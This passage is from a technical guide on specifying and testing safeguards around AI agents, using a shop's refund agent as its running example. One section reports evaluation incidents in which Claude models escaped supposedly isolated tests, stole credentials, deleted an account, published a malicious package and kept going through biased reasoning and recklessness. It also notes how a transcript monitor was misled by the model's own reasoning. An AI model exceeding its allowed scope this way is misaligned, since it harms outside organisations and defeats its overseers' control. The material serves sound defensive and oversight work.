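| A member of staff issues a refund on the provider's website | No | Set a limit with the provider and add the refund to the customer's total |

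The shop could close several of these gaps by running a small payment service. Only this service would hold the provider's key, and it would reject any refund for the wrong customer or above the limit. `issue_refund`, the overnight job and any script would all have to go through it. Arcjet similarly advises integrators to keep authorisation in the services that the tools call. Staff with a login to the provider's website, or a hosted tool with its own access to the account, could still bypass the service.

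The table may still lack a row. The shop can check by using the method of Toyoda and colleagues and comparing the safeguard's log with an independent record, the payment provider's statement. If the statement lists 212 refunds for one day and the log contains 205 allowed calls, at least seven refunds bypassed the check. Matching refunds to calls by order number will show which ones, and the shop can then trace how each was paid. Store credit won't appear on the provider's statement, so the shop has to compare the log's store credit entries with its own accounts.

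## Verify a safeguard that another organisation runs

The shop can compare its own log with the payment provider's statement to find refunds that bypassed its check. If another company runs the safeguard, the integrator may have no access to its settings or logs, and may be tempted to take that company's word that the safeguard works.

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The tests ran in environments built by Irregular, a company that assesses the security risks of AI models. The environments were connected to the internet, although they were supposed to be offline.

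The safeguard that failed here was isolation, which works by leaving no way out, whereas a monitoring mode inspects activity and returns verdicts. Anthropic and Irregular both relied on the isolation, but neither had properly checked it, and nobody noticed the problem for about six months. A team makes the same kind of mistake when it assumes that "monitor" will stop a refund.

### What the prompt said and what the network allowed

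Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, where the model had to break into a target machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden information, the "flag". According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. Such limits may have seemed unnecessary because the model supposedly couldn't reach anything outside the exercise.

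There was more than one route to the internet. One test machine had a direct connection. In another test, Anthropic later explained, the model got out through its target machines, which were online. A connection test run only from the model's own machine might have failed in that case, wrongly suggesting that the environment was sealed.

Anthropic attributes the open connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", but also to a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. A misunderstanding might mean that Irregular thought a test needed the internet while Anthropic thought it was sealed, whereas a misconfiguration means that both wanted a sealed environment and somebody got a setting wrong. Neither company appears to have published what each believed about the tests' network access. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that the isolation controls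 were not configured for the tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), which is consistent with either explanation. A written agreement about network access could have prevented a misunderstanding, but a test of the network would have caught either problem.

### Three incidents, then a fourth

Anthropic started looking for such cases on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped a sealed test environment. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July, Anthropic had identified three incidents across six runs.

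The fourth incident happened in January and was discovered in August, while Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The first search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access, so the review itself had a coverage gap. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases of similar severity.

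| Model | Effect on outsiders | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials and user data from a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target; one run also deleted a user account | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then accessed a security company's database | The session timed out |
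| An internal research model | Broke into a company's system after its own target had shut down | The model recognised that the company was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Gained administrator access to an outside system and read one person's personal information | The run used up its token budget |

By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected by the first incidents, and neither had detected the activity. Reading a sample of transcripts would probably not have revealed the problem either. With six bad runs in 141,006, a reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. But the outside connection was presumably also open in many runs where the model never used it, so a single attempt to reach an external address could have exposed the fault.

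In the fourth incident, a second control also failed. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable, so the task was impossible, and it tried to end the run with the command provided for that purpose. The command failed because Anthropic's own test software was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times.

### Why everything depended on isolation

The test models still had their safety training, but Anthropic had deliberately left off the classifiers and monitoring that it normally uses to prevent misuse of its released models. It wanted to measure what the models could do, and a classifier that blocks hacking would have ended the tests almost at once. Anthropic later ran the classifiers from three released models over transcripts of the first three incidents, and all the classifiers triggered on the instructions, before the model had done anything.

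Leaving these safeguards off is reasonable if the environment really is sealed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely been "relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. Anthropic had spent the spring hardening its own systems, for instance by blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, but that work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by other organisations.

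An integrator should test a safeguard before turning off another that covers the same risk. Suppose the shop hires a testing company to attack a copy of its refund agent. The company promises to connect the copy to the payment provider's test mode, where no money moves, so the shop removes its refund limit for the test. If the company connects the copy to the live account by mistake, the copy will pay out real refunds with no limit.

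### Two accounts of the cause

In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents more on how the test was set up and run than on misaligned models. In the prompt, Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access and asked them to capture a flag. The models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise, a belief Anthropic considered arguably reasonable.

By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its fuller assessment found two kinds of misaligned behaviour. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

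The most worrying evidence came from Mythos 5. The researchers showed the tool results from the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the run the model's reasoning had clearly done so for only about 1% of its actions. When the researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might be, but was about as likely to carry on. It abandoned its original route only when the results included an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet.

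Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In replays, it acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. A notice on that system prohibiting access reduced this to about 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero.

These experiments are limited because Anthropic was investigating its own models, replayed only parts of the runs, and used other models to simulate some responses and grade the results. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to conceal what they did.

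The two accounts are compatible, and Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. The later account shows integrators how risky it is to rely on the model to notice a mistake and stop. The internal research model did stop by itself, but when the researchers replayed the run from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

### What Irregular and METR add

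Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, describes the internet access as unintentional and focuses on the incident with the similar company name. Irregular's engineers had chosen a name they believed to be fictional and missed a real domain that matched it. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. It says they were hard to spot because the log of a hacking test is full of suspicious activity even when the test goes to plan. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions and agree them with the customer.

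Outsiders can verify little of this. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic reports a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, computer scientist Alan Woodward pointed out that Irregular's explanations for the name clash imply different failures with different remedies, and complained that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected other customers.

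At least three other companies were affected. OpenAI reports that its models also reached the internet from Irregular tests "intended to be isolated". *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta and Google were affected too, and that Irregular considers all four companies' cases a single issue. Having well-known customers is therefore poor evidence that anyone has tested a supplier's safeguards, since each customer may assume that another has.

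METR's investigation should eventually provide a more independent account. Its agreement with Anthropic covers an initial eight weeks. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR did not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026.

In October, METR did publish *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which readers could easily mistake for the investigation. The review is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although the published review contains no redactions. When a supplier says that outsiders have reviewed its safeguard, an integrator should ask what the reviewers could see and whether they tested anything themselves.

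### What Anthropic now asks of its partners

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The table compares how each practice would probably have affected these incidents.

| Practice | Would it have exposed the open connection? | Would it have limited the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Verify isolation before every evaluation | Yes, before any run, if the check covered every route out | Yes, by preventing the run |
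| Have the model try to escape, under close supervision | Probably, before any run | Yes, by preventing the run |
| Confirm that the task can be solved | No | Perhaps, since models strayed after failing to reach or defeat their targets |
| State the scope of the exercise as instructions | No | Probably, but not reliably |
| Monitor in real time and end any run that leaves the scope | Only after a model had gone online | Yes |

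The check has to come before every evaluation because both the environment and the outside world can change between tests. Irregular notes that after engineers choose a fictional name, somebody may register a real domain that matches it.

Anthropic recommends running the escape test without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox, so that a successful escape does no harm. But if the tester disconnects the whole setup, the model can't get online even if the inner environment has an open route. The outer sandbox should therefore record any attempt to connect, and somebody should separately check the network configuration that the real run will use.

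A task that is solvable at the start may become unsolvable during the run. The internal research model lost its target because the machine was configured to shut down after 24 hours, and the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its target. Both tasks could have passed a check before the run. A working command for giving up would have helped more than such a check. When the researchers replayed the research model's run with permission to abandon a broken task, it gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

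Real-time monitoring can't stop a model from finding an open connection, but it could have ended the January run soon after the model went online. The companies could then have fixed the fault before the other three incidents. Anthropic's own new monitor blocks a suspicious tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

A monitor can also repeat the model's mistake. Anthropic tested an existing monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic now recommends that monitors also receive network traffic, which provides evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own account.

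An isolation check doesn't help with tests that need internet access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate set of tests. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Protection in such a test depends on the scope instructions, the monitoring and the model's own behaviour.

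### Claims and instructions

Anthropic now asks partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody misconfigures the network, the instruction still applies, whereas the claim about the environment becomes false and gives the model a reason to misread what it finds. When real security scanners installed Mythos 5's package, for example, the model took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

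A model can ignore an instruction. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run from points near harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had received, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, the model never stopped.

These replays started after the model had committed to a course of action, so they don't show how well an instruction in the original prompt would have worked. Anthropic thinks clear limits on scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. However, the runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so an instruction given only at the start would have been far back in the context by the end.

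If the testing company had connected the shop's live account to the test, the claim "No real money moves in this environment" would be false, but the instruction "Issue refunds only for the 50 test orders on this list" could still protect the shop. Before the test begins, the shop should also make one small refund itself and check whether any money leaves that account.

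## Write the contract and the documentation

Irregular plans to agree each test's assumptions with the customer, and the same approach would suit safeguards. An integrator can turn its answers to the five questions about each safeguard into a contract, a written statement of what the safeguard guarantees, under which conditions, and what it leaves to the integrator. The contract doesn't have to be a legal document, since its main readers are the people who build, change and test the system.

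### Obligations on both sides

The idea of a contract between parts of a program comes from software engineering. Meyer (1992) explains it in *Applying “Design by Contract”* with the example of a courier in Paris. The customer must hand over a package of no more than 5 kg and pay 100 francs, and the courier must deliver it within four hours. If the package weighs 8 kg, the courier has no obligation to the customer.

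In a program, the caller's obligation is a precondition, which must be true before the call, and the component's is a postcondition, which must be true afterwards. Meyer treats every violation as a bug, which is in the calling program if a precondition was false and in the component if a postcondition was false.

Suppose the shop buys a refund check that expects amounts in pence, but the shop's program sends pounds. A refund of £4,000 arrives as the number 4000, which the check reads as £40 and allows. If the contract contains the precondition "amount in pence", the shop knows the fault is in its own program. Without that precondition, the shop and the vendor could each blame the other.

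Under Meyer's "No Hidden Clauses" rule, a customer who meets all the stated obligations is entitled to the stated result. A vendor breaks this rule if it promises on one page to block flagged replies and mentions only on another that the promise doesn't hold for streamed ones. Meyer also treats a missing postcondition as one that any outcome satisfies. A vendor that describes a mode only as "monitors tool calls" has therefore promised nothing about what happens to those calls.

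Meyer's advice against duplicate checks suits safeguards less well. He wants one party to be responsible for each condition, because redundant checks make software more complex. But his rules are for honest parties, and a refund agent takes requests from people who may be trying to cheat. The shop's payment service should verify who owns an order even if a tool guardrail has already done so. The contract should still name the party responsible for each condition, or each team may leave it to the other.

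### Assumptions of use

A precondition applies to a single call, but a safeguard also depends on conditions that must stay true between calls, for example that nobody has given the payment key to another program.

The car industry handles this through ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. A company that makes a microcontroller may not know which car it will end up in, so it can't analyse the dangers of that car. The standard lets the company develop the part as a "safety element out of context". The company records its assumptions about the car as "assumptions of use", for example that a separate circuit will restart the chip if it freezes. Whoever builds the part into a car has to confirm that each assumption holds, or change something if it doesn't.

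A guardrail vendor is in a similar position, because it doesn't know what its customers' agents can do. For the refund check, the assumptions might be:

- The program doesn't contact the payment provider until it has a verdict.
- The customer's identity comes from the login session, not from text that the model wrote.
- Only the shop's payment service has the provider's key.
- Somebody looks at the queue of unchecked refunds at least every four hours.

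For each assumption, the shop should name the person who confirms it and say how they do so. The Anthropic tests depended on an assumption that nobody had confirmed this way.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) makes the same division for agents. In its refund example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. A component has to meet such a guarantee only while the assumption is true. If the policy service returns the wrong limit, the agent can overpay hundreds of customers without breaking its contract. The shop therefore has to monitor the assumptions as well as the safeguard.

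### A one-page template

The template below has nine fields. The trigger point and time limit cover when the check runs, and the verdict values, their effects and the enforcer cover who acts. Two others describe coverage and behaviour on failure, and the last two let somebody verify the rest. The right-hand column shows the entries for a refund check that an outside vendor runs and the shop calls from a tool guardrail on `issue_refund`.

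| Field | What to write | Refund check |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger point | When the check starts, and what has to wait for it | Starts when an agent calls `issue_refund`. The payment waits for the verdict. |
| Coverage | What the check receives, and which routes miss it | Order number, amount in pence, customer and conversation, for every call to `issue_refund`. Misses store credit, the overnight retry job and refunds that staff issue on the provider's website. |
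| Verdict values | Every value that the program may have to handle | "Allowed", "flagged", "not run" |
| Effect of each verdict | What happens to the action | Allowed: pay. Flagged: refuse and pass the case to staff. Not run: put the refund in a queue. |
| Who enforces | The code or person that produces the effect | The function `checked_refund` in the shop's program, which the payments team owns. The vendor only returns a verdict. |
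| Time limit | How long the program waits | 500 ms, after which the verdict is "not run" |
| Behaviour on failure | Open or closed, and how work resumes | Closed. The program repeats the check when the service is back. After four hours, a member of staff decides. |
| Evidence left behind | What a reviewer can look at later | One record per call, with the order number, verdict, reason and contract version. The payments team compares these with the provider's statement every morning. |
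| Version | What the contract describes, and which changes end it | Contract 3, for check 2.4 and the limits file of 1 December 2026. Review it after any change to the agent's tools, the SDK or the check. |

The guarantee's coverage field lists three gaps, which are the most useful part of the page for somebody who later adds a store-credit tool.

The version field needs more than a number, because a safeguard can lose coverage even when nobody has changed it. In API7's gateway, an integrator can attach a guardrail to `openai/*`, which covers every model whose name starts with `openai/`. If a colleague later creates a separate entry for `openai/gpt-4o`, requests for that model use only the guardrails on the new entry. The old guardrail no longer inspects that traffic, though its settings are the same.

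The refund limit will probably change more often than anything else on the page. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying companies' agents, puts such limits in a separate "operating envelope" with its own version number, and the contract refers to it. The shop could then raise its daily limit from £100 to £120 per customer without reissuing the contract.

The shop can also record how firmly it enforces each rule. Weng and colleagues distinguish three levels, "prompt-only", "code-checked" and "capability-bound". A refund limit is prompt-only if it exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, code-checked if a tool guardrail rejects larger amounts, and capability-bound if the agent's access to the payment provider doesn't allow larger refunds. Weng and colleagues also distinguish the contract a component needs from the one its code implements. If the shop fills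 in the template from its existing code, it will get the implemented contract, which can't show which rules the code is missing. It should write down what the refund agent needs before looking at the code.

### Why "not run" should be a verdict

If a check has only two possible verdicts, one that crashed can be mistaken for one that found no problem, as in the OpenAI library's default mode. A third value, "not run", prevents this only if the program starts with that value rather than treating it as another error to catch.

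```python
def checked_refund(call):
    record = {"order": call.order, "verdict": "not_run",
              "reason": "no usable answer"}
    try:
        answer = refund_check(call, timeout=0.5)
        if answer in ("allowed", "flagged"):
            record.update(verdict=answer, reason=None)
    except Exception as error:
        record["reason"] = type(error).__name__
    write_log(record)

    if record["verdict"] == "allowed":
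        pay(call)
    elif record["verdict"] == "flagged":
        refuse(call)
    else:
        queue(call)
```

The verdict in the record is "not run" before the check begins, and only a recognised answer can change it. The program pays the refund only if the verdict is "allowed", so a timeout, a crash or an unfamiliar word from a new version of the check leaves the refund in the queue. If a programmer wrote `if record["verdict"] != "flagged"` instead, the program would also pay when the verdict was still "not run". If writing the log fails, the function stops before the payment, so no refund goes out without a record.

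This function can't record a refund that never reaches it, such as one issued by the overnight job. To include those refunds in its reports, the shop can compare its log with the provider's statement and count every refund missing from the log as "not run".

The value matters in observe-only trials too. Suppose the shop tries a new check on 5,000 honest requests. The check flags 40 and times out on another 1,000. The false alarm rate is 40 out of 4,000, or 1%. If the shop counts the timeouts as clean, it will calculate a rate of 0.8% and underestimate how many customers it will turn away once the check starts blocking requests.

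API7 already separates some of these cases. Its usage records list the guardrails that applied to a request and the first reason one was bypassed. But in monitor mode, a failed check can appear as `would_block` with a tag such as `custom_timeout`. A team that counts every `would_block` as a false alarm or an attack without reading the tags will misclassify outages.

Runtime verification means checking a program's behaviour while it runs. Research in this field has used more than two values for years, because a run still in progress may have neither kept nor broken a rule. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* also does this, giving each contract one of three values during a run. "Not run" covers a different case, where the result is unknown because the check didn't happen, not because the run is unfinished. In both cases, a yes-or-no answer would report a result that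 hasn't been established.

### What two guards stop together

Venners, who interviewed Meyer in 2003, quotes a line from one of Meyer's books saying that in large systems "the individual quality of the various elements involved is not enough". For example, two safeguards can each have a good catch rate and still not be enough when combined.

Guard A detects 90% of harmful requests and blocks what it flags. It is available 99% of the time and fails open. Guard B detects 80% of harmful requests but does not block them. The team that installed the guards believes both always block.

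The team expects a harmful request to get through only when both guards miss it. If the guards' errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 20 in every 1,000 harmful requests.

In the real system, Guard B stops nothing, so its 80% doesn't reduce the total. Guard A is working for 990 of the 1,000 requests and misses 10% of those, or 99. The other 10 requests arrive during its outages and go through unchecked. In total, 109 requests get through, more than five times what the team expects.

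Multiplying the figures in Guard A's contract gives the same result. The guard stops a harmful request only if it is available and catches the request, which happens in 0.99 × 0.90 = 89.1% of cases. If 5% of harmful requests arrive by a route that Guard A doesn't cover, it stops 0.95 × 89.1% = 84.6% of all harmful requests, and about 154 in 1,000 get through.

Safeguards often miss the same requests, though, and then the team's estimate of 20 is too low even for two guards that always block. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two checks that inspect the same input. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that each one misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

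*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

For these guards, *p*₁ is 0.10 and *p*₂ is 0.20, so the formula gives 0.02 + 0.12ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, both guards miss the same 80 requests in 1,000 instead of 20. The correlation can't go above about 0.67, where both miss the same 100. Guard B then misses everything Guard A misses, so it adds no protection while Guard A is working.

The table gives the number of harmful requests per 1,000 that get through in each setup, assuming Guard B is always available and Guard A's outages are random.

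| Setup | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| What the team believes: both always block | 20 | 80 |
| The real system: A fails open, B observes | 109 | 109 |
| A fails closed, B observes | 99 | 99 |
| A fails open, B blocks | 22 | 81 |

Guard B only observes, so 109 requests get through whatever the correlation. But the correlation affects how much the team can learn from Guard B's log. If the errors are independent, Guard B flags about 87 of those requests, so anyone who reads the log will soon see that something is wrong. With a correlation of 0.5, it flags only about 28.

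The table also shows which setting to change first. Making Guard A fail closed prevents 10 of the 109 and turns away 1% of honest customers. Letting Guard B block prevents 87 if the errors are independent but only 28 if they are correlated, and adds Guard B's false alarms to Guard A's.

Alotaibi and Ahmed built and tested a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023. Wherever they had enough data to compare, combining the safeguards' separately measured miss rates underestimated the miss rate of the real stack. The same method also underestimated how often the stack refused harmless requests, giving 60% when the measured rate was 83%. They couldn't show that particular pairs of safeguards shared a weakness. Much of the overlap in the safeguards' misses arose because some harmful requests were more likely than others to succeed, whichever safeguard was in place.

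The study tested an old model and a stack that refuses most harmless requests, so its exact rates are a poor guide to those in a shop. It still gives reason to distrust a bare "catches 90%" in a contract, because a stack's catch rate has to be measured on the stack itself, and even a single safeguard's rate depends on who is attacking. The best safeguard in the study let through 3% of one adversary's attacks and 19% of another's. A catch rate in a contract should therefore come with the test set, the type of attack and the date.

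### Put the effect in the name

A contract can correct a misleading name, but choosing a better name is easier. Vendors of AI safeguards could copy how two older technologies distinguish observing from blocking.

A website can send browsers a header called `Content-Security-Policy`, which lists the sources a page may load scripts and other material from. The browser refuses anything else. If the site sends the same rules in a header called `Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only`, the browser loads everything and reports what it would have refused. The mode is part of the name, so readers can tell without documentation that the header doesn't block anything. A site can send both headers to enforce its current rules while it tries out stricter ones.

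Even from this name, the site's owner can't tell where the reports go. Unless the owner supplies an address for them, they appear only in the developer console of each visitor's browser, where almost nobody will look.

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, uses admission control to inspect requests to create or change something before the cluster accepts them. For one type of rule, the ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, an administrator chooses from three actions to take when a request breaks the rule. "Deny" rejects the request, "Warn" sends a warning to whoever made it, and "Audit" adds a note to the audit log. A rule can both warn and audit. "Warn" and "Audit" are clearer names than "monitor" because a reader can tell from them who gets the finding.

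A separate setting, `failurePolicy`, controls what happens when a rule can't be evaluated. Its values are "Fail" and "Ignore". If a rule with the "Audit" action can't be evaluated and its failure policy is "Fail", Kubernetes records the failure in the audit log and lets the request continue. A trial rule therefore can't cause an outage by breaking, whereas a LiteLLM safeguard can when its flagged action is "monitor" and `fail_open` is false.

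However, even a good name doesn't tell administrators what a mode checks. Kubernetes has another admission check, for the security settings of pods, the small units in which it runs software. Its modes are `enforce`, `audit` and `warn`. Administrators usually create pods indirectly, through a template called a Deployment. The `warn` and `audit` modes inspect the template, but `enforce` acts only on the pods. Under `enforce`, Kubernetes will accept a Deployment that breaks the rules and then refuse to create its pods, which can confuse an administrator who saw the Deployment accepted.

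A vendor of AI safeguards could replace its single "mode" with three settings:

| Setting | Possible values |
|---|---|
| `check_runs` | `before_action`, `alongside_action`, `after_action` |
| `on_flagged` | `record_only`, `warn_caller`, `block` |
| `on_failure` | `let_through`, `hold` |

The shop's developers could then see from the settings file that `alongside_action` and `block` are an unreliable pair. The product should refuse to start until somebody has chosen a value for each setting. Kubernetes has no default action for a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, so somebody has to choose one. Three required choices will annoy customers who only want to try the product, and vendors have a commercial reason to make setup easy. A vendor that wants a default could choose `record_only` and print a notice at every start that the safeguard isn't blocking anything.

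### Documentation that falls behind the code

Suppliers' documentation can also be wrong, often because the code has changed since. In April 2026, *docs(guardrails): add during_call mode to Model Armor guardrail docs* (wadhah101, 2026) proposed two corrections to LiteLLM's page on Model Armor, Google's safeguard for prompts and replies. The page listed the `pre_call` and `post_call` modes but not `during_call`, which an earlier code change had added. It also described `post_call` as checking "input & output", when it checks only the output.

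The second error is worse, because an integrator who believed the page might choose `post_call` alone, expecting it to inspect both customers' messages and the model's replies. Nothing would then inspect the messages. An automated reviewer rated the correction as having "no security impact" because it changed no code, but the correction does affect the security of systems that people build from LiteLLM's documentation.

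One page can't show how common such errors are. But a supplier can make them easier to spot by giving the version for which it last verified a statement, as LiteLLM does for the fields that Lakera's check reads. The supplier can also keep the answers in one place. API7's page on guardrail policies covers the hook point, the message window, attachments, and each mode's effect and records, but it links to three other pages for coverage by route, streaming and failures. An integrator who reads only the first page will know what "block" does to a flagged request, but not what happens if the check is unavailable.

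The best documentation for an integrator would be the template, filled in by the supplier once for each mode. The supplier can complete the trigger point, coverage, verdict values and failure behaviour. It should leave "who enforces" blank wherever the integrator has to write the enforcement code.

### What EU law requires suppliers to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires some suppliers to give information to the companies that use or build on their products. The relevant articles are *Article 13*, *Article 25* and *Article 53*, and their current wording is in the European Commission's online edition. Of these, only the duties in Article 53 apply as of December 2026.

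| Provision | Who has to inform whom | What they have to provide | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The provider of a high-risk AI system informs deployers, the organisations that use it | Instructions for use, including tested accuracy, circumstances that may reduce it, human oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret logs | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
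| Article 25(2) | The original provider informs a company that has taken over the role of provider | Technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, where relevant | Same dates |
| Article 25(4) | A supplier of AI systems, models, tools, services, components or processes informs the provider of a high-risk system that uses them | The information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply, as set out in a written agreement | Same dates |
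| Article 53(1)(b) | The provider of a general-purpose AI model informs companies that intend to build it into an AI system | Documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations | 2 August 2025 |

The two later dates come from an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm White & Case, the EU hurried the amendment through before 2 August 2026, when most of the high-risk rules would otherwise have taken effect. It entered into force on 27 July. The 2027 date applies to systems with high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and the 2028 date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

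The amendment delayed Article 25 but strengthened it. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the amendment added duties to disclose failure modes and give access for testing, and made breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) subject to fines. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

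The delay did not affect Article 53. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, confirms that the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of these models could be fined starting a year later. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Articles 13 and 25(4) would give the shop no rights against its guardrail vendor, even after 2027, because a refund agent is not on the list of high-risk uses. The company that provides the agent's language model must give the shop documentation under Article 53. The minimum contents, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII*, include the model's intended tasks, its input and output formats, how it interacts with outside software, and the tools needed to integrate it. They don't specifically include what a safeguard does with a verdict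 or what happens during an outage. A guardrail that only sorts text into categories is probably not a general-purpose model, in which case Article 53 doesn't cover it.

However, a company that sells an agent for screening job applicants, which is a high-risk use, will need a written agreement with its guardrail vendor from December 2027. The agreement must cover the information and access that the vendor provides. The Act leaves the details to the two companies, so a filled-in template could serve as an annex. The EU's AI Office may also publish voluntary model terms.

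Article 25(4) doesn't apply to those who offer tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Article 53 has a narrower exception for open-source models, which excludes those with systemic risks. A provider can also avoid the duty to cooperate in Article 25(2) by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that builds its applicant-screening agent on a system with such a statement will have to find the failure modes itself.

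### Contracts that nobody reads

A sceptic could object that the contract is one more document nobody will read, and that it will be accurate when it is written but out of date six months later. It may then do more harm than having no contract, because people will trust it. The Model Armor page shows that even widely used documentation goes out of date.

The objection is a good argument against long contracts, and against writing one for every minor filter. A keyword filter on a chat reply may need three lines. The full page is for checks that guard actions which nobody can undo. But the shop can also make the contract part of the system, so that it stays accurate whether or not anyone reads it. It can keep the main fields in a settings file that the program loads:

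```yaml
safeguard: refund-check
contract_version: 3
check_version: "2.4"
limits_file: limits-2026-12-01.yaml
runs_before: issue_refund
time_limit_ms: 500
effects:
  allowed: pay
  flagged: refuse
  not_run: queue
```

If a developer changes `not_run` to `pay`, the agent's behaviour and its description change together, and the reviewer sees one plain line. The shop can require the payments team's approval for any edit to this file.

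The program must reject a file that contains any setting it doesn't recognize or support. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, some events don't support matchers, and if a developer adds one to a hook for such an event, Claude Code silently ignores it and runs the hook every time. This adds checks rather than skipping them, but the file still misdescribes the system. If the refund program ignored a misspelt `time_limt_ms` instead of refusing to start, it might wait indefinitely for a verdict.

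The shop needs contract tests to check that the vendor's service behaves as the contract says, because a settings file can't guarantee it. Each test makes a real call and compares the result with one of the contract's promises. One test could use the payment provider's test mode to submit a refund on another customer's order, and fail if any payment appears. Another could disconnect the check and fail unless the refund enters the queue. The shop can run the tests every night and whenever a version number in the settings file changes, so that an outdated promise causes a test to fail within a day.

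Some entries will still depend on people. Software tests cannot show that staff check the queue every four hours, but the program can measure how long refunds wait and alert the payments team when one has waited too long.

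## Test the assembled system

Both contract tests for the refund check depend on what happens to the refund, not on what the check returns. The shop should test the whole refund agent the same way. If the agent should refuse a refund, the test passes only when no refund appears at the payment provider. A "blocked" entry in a log or an exception in the program shows only that some code flagged the refund, not that the refund was stopped. In adeelmc's report on the OpenAI Agents SDK, the exception appeared as expected, but tools ran anyway.

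### Count refunds, not log entries

Even a detailed record of a run can fail to show that a safeguard has stopped working. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced ten kinds of fault into five multi-agent applications. In 25 runs, they overrode the guardrail's verdict so that a request it should have blocked went through. They then asked five language models to rank the likely faults from the records. No model put the bypassed guardrail among its top three guesses in more than one of the 25 runs. The models usually concluded that nothing was wrong, because a forged "pass" looks the same as a real one. Comparing the record with that of a normal run didn't help.

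The models had to diagnose the fault without knowing which requests the guardrail should have blocked. A tester can avoid this problem with a canary, a harmless input that should trigger the safeguard. The shop knows in advance that the check should stop the canary, so if the canary's refund appears on the provider's statement, the check failed to stop it, whatever the log contains.

The shop needs two test requests:

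- *A forbidden refund*, which is the canary: £1.01 on an order that belongs to a different test customer.
- *A permitted refund*: £1.02 on the customer's own order.

The odd amounts make the refunds easy to find on the statement. Without the permitted refund, a broken agent that can't pay anyone would seem safe because it makes no wrong payments.

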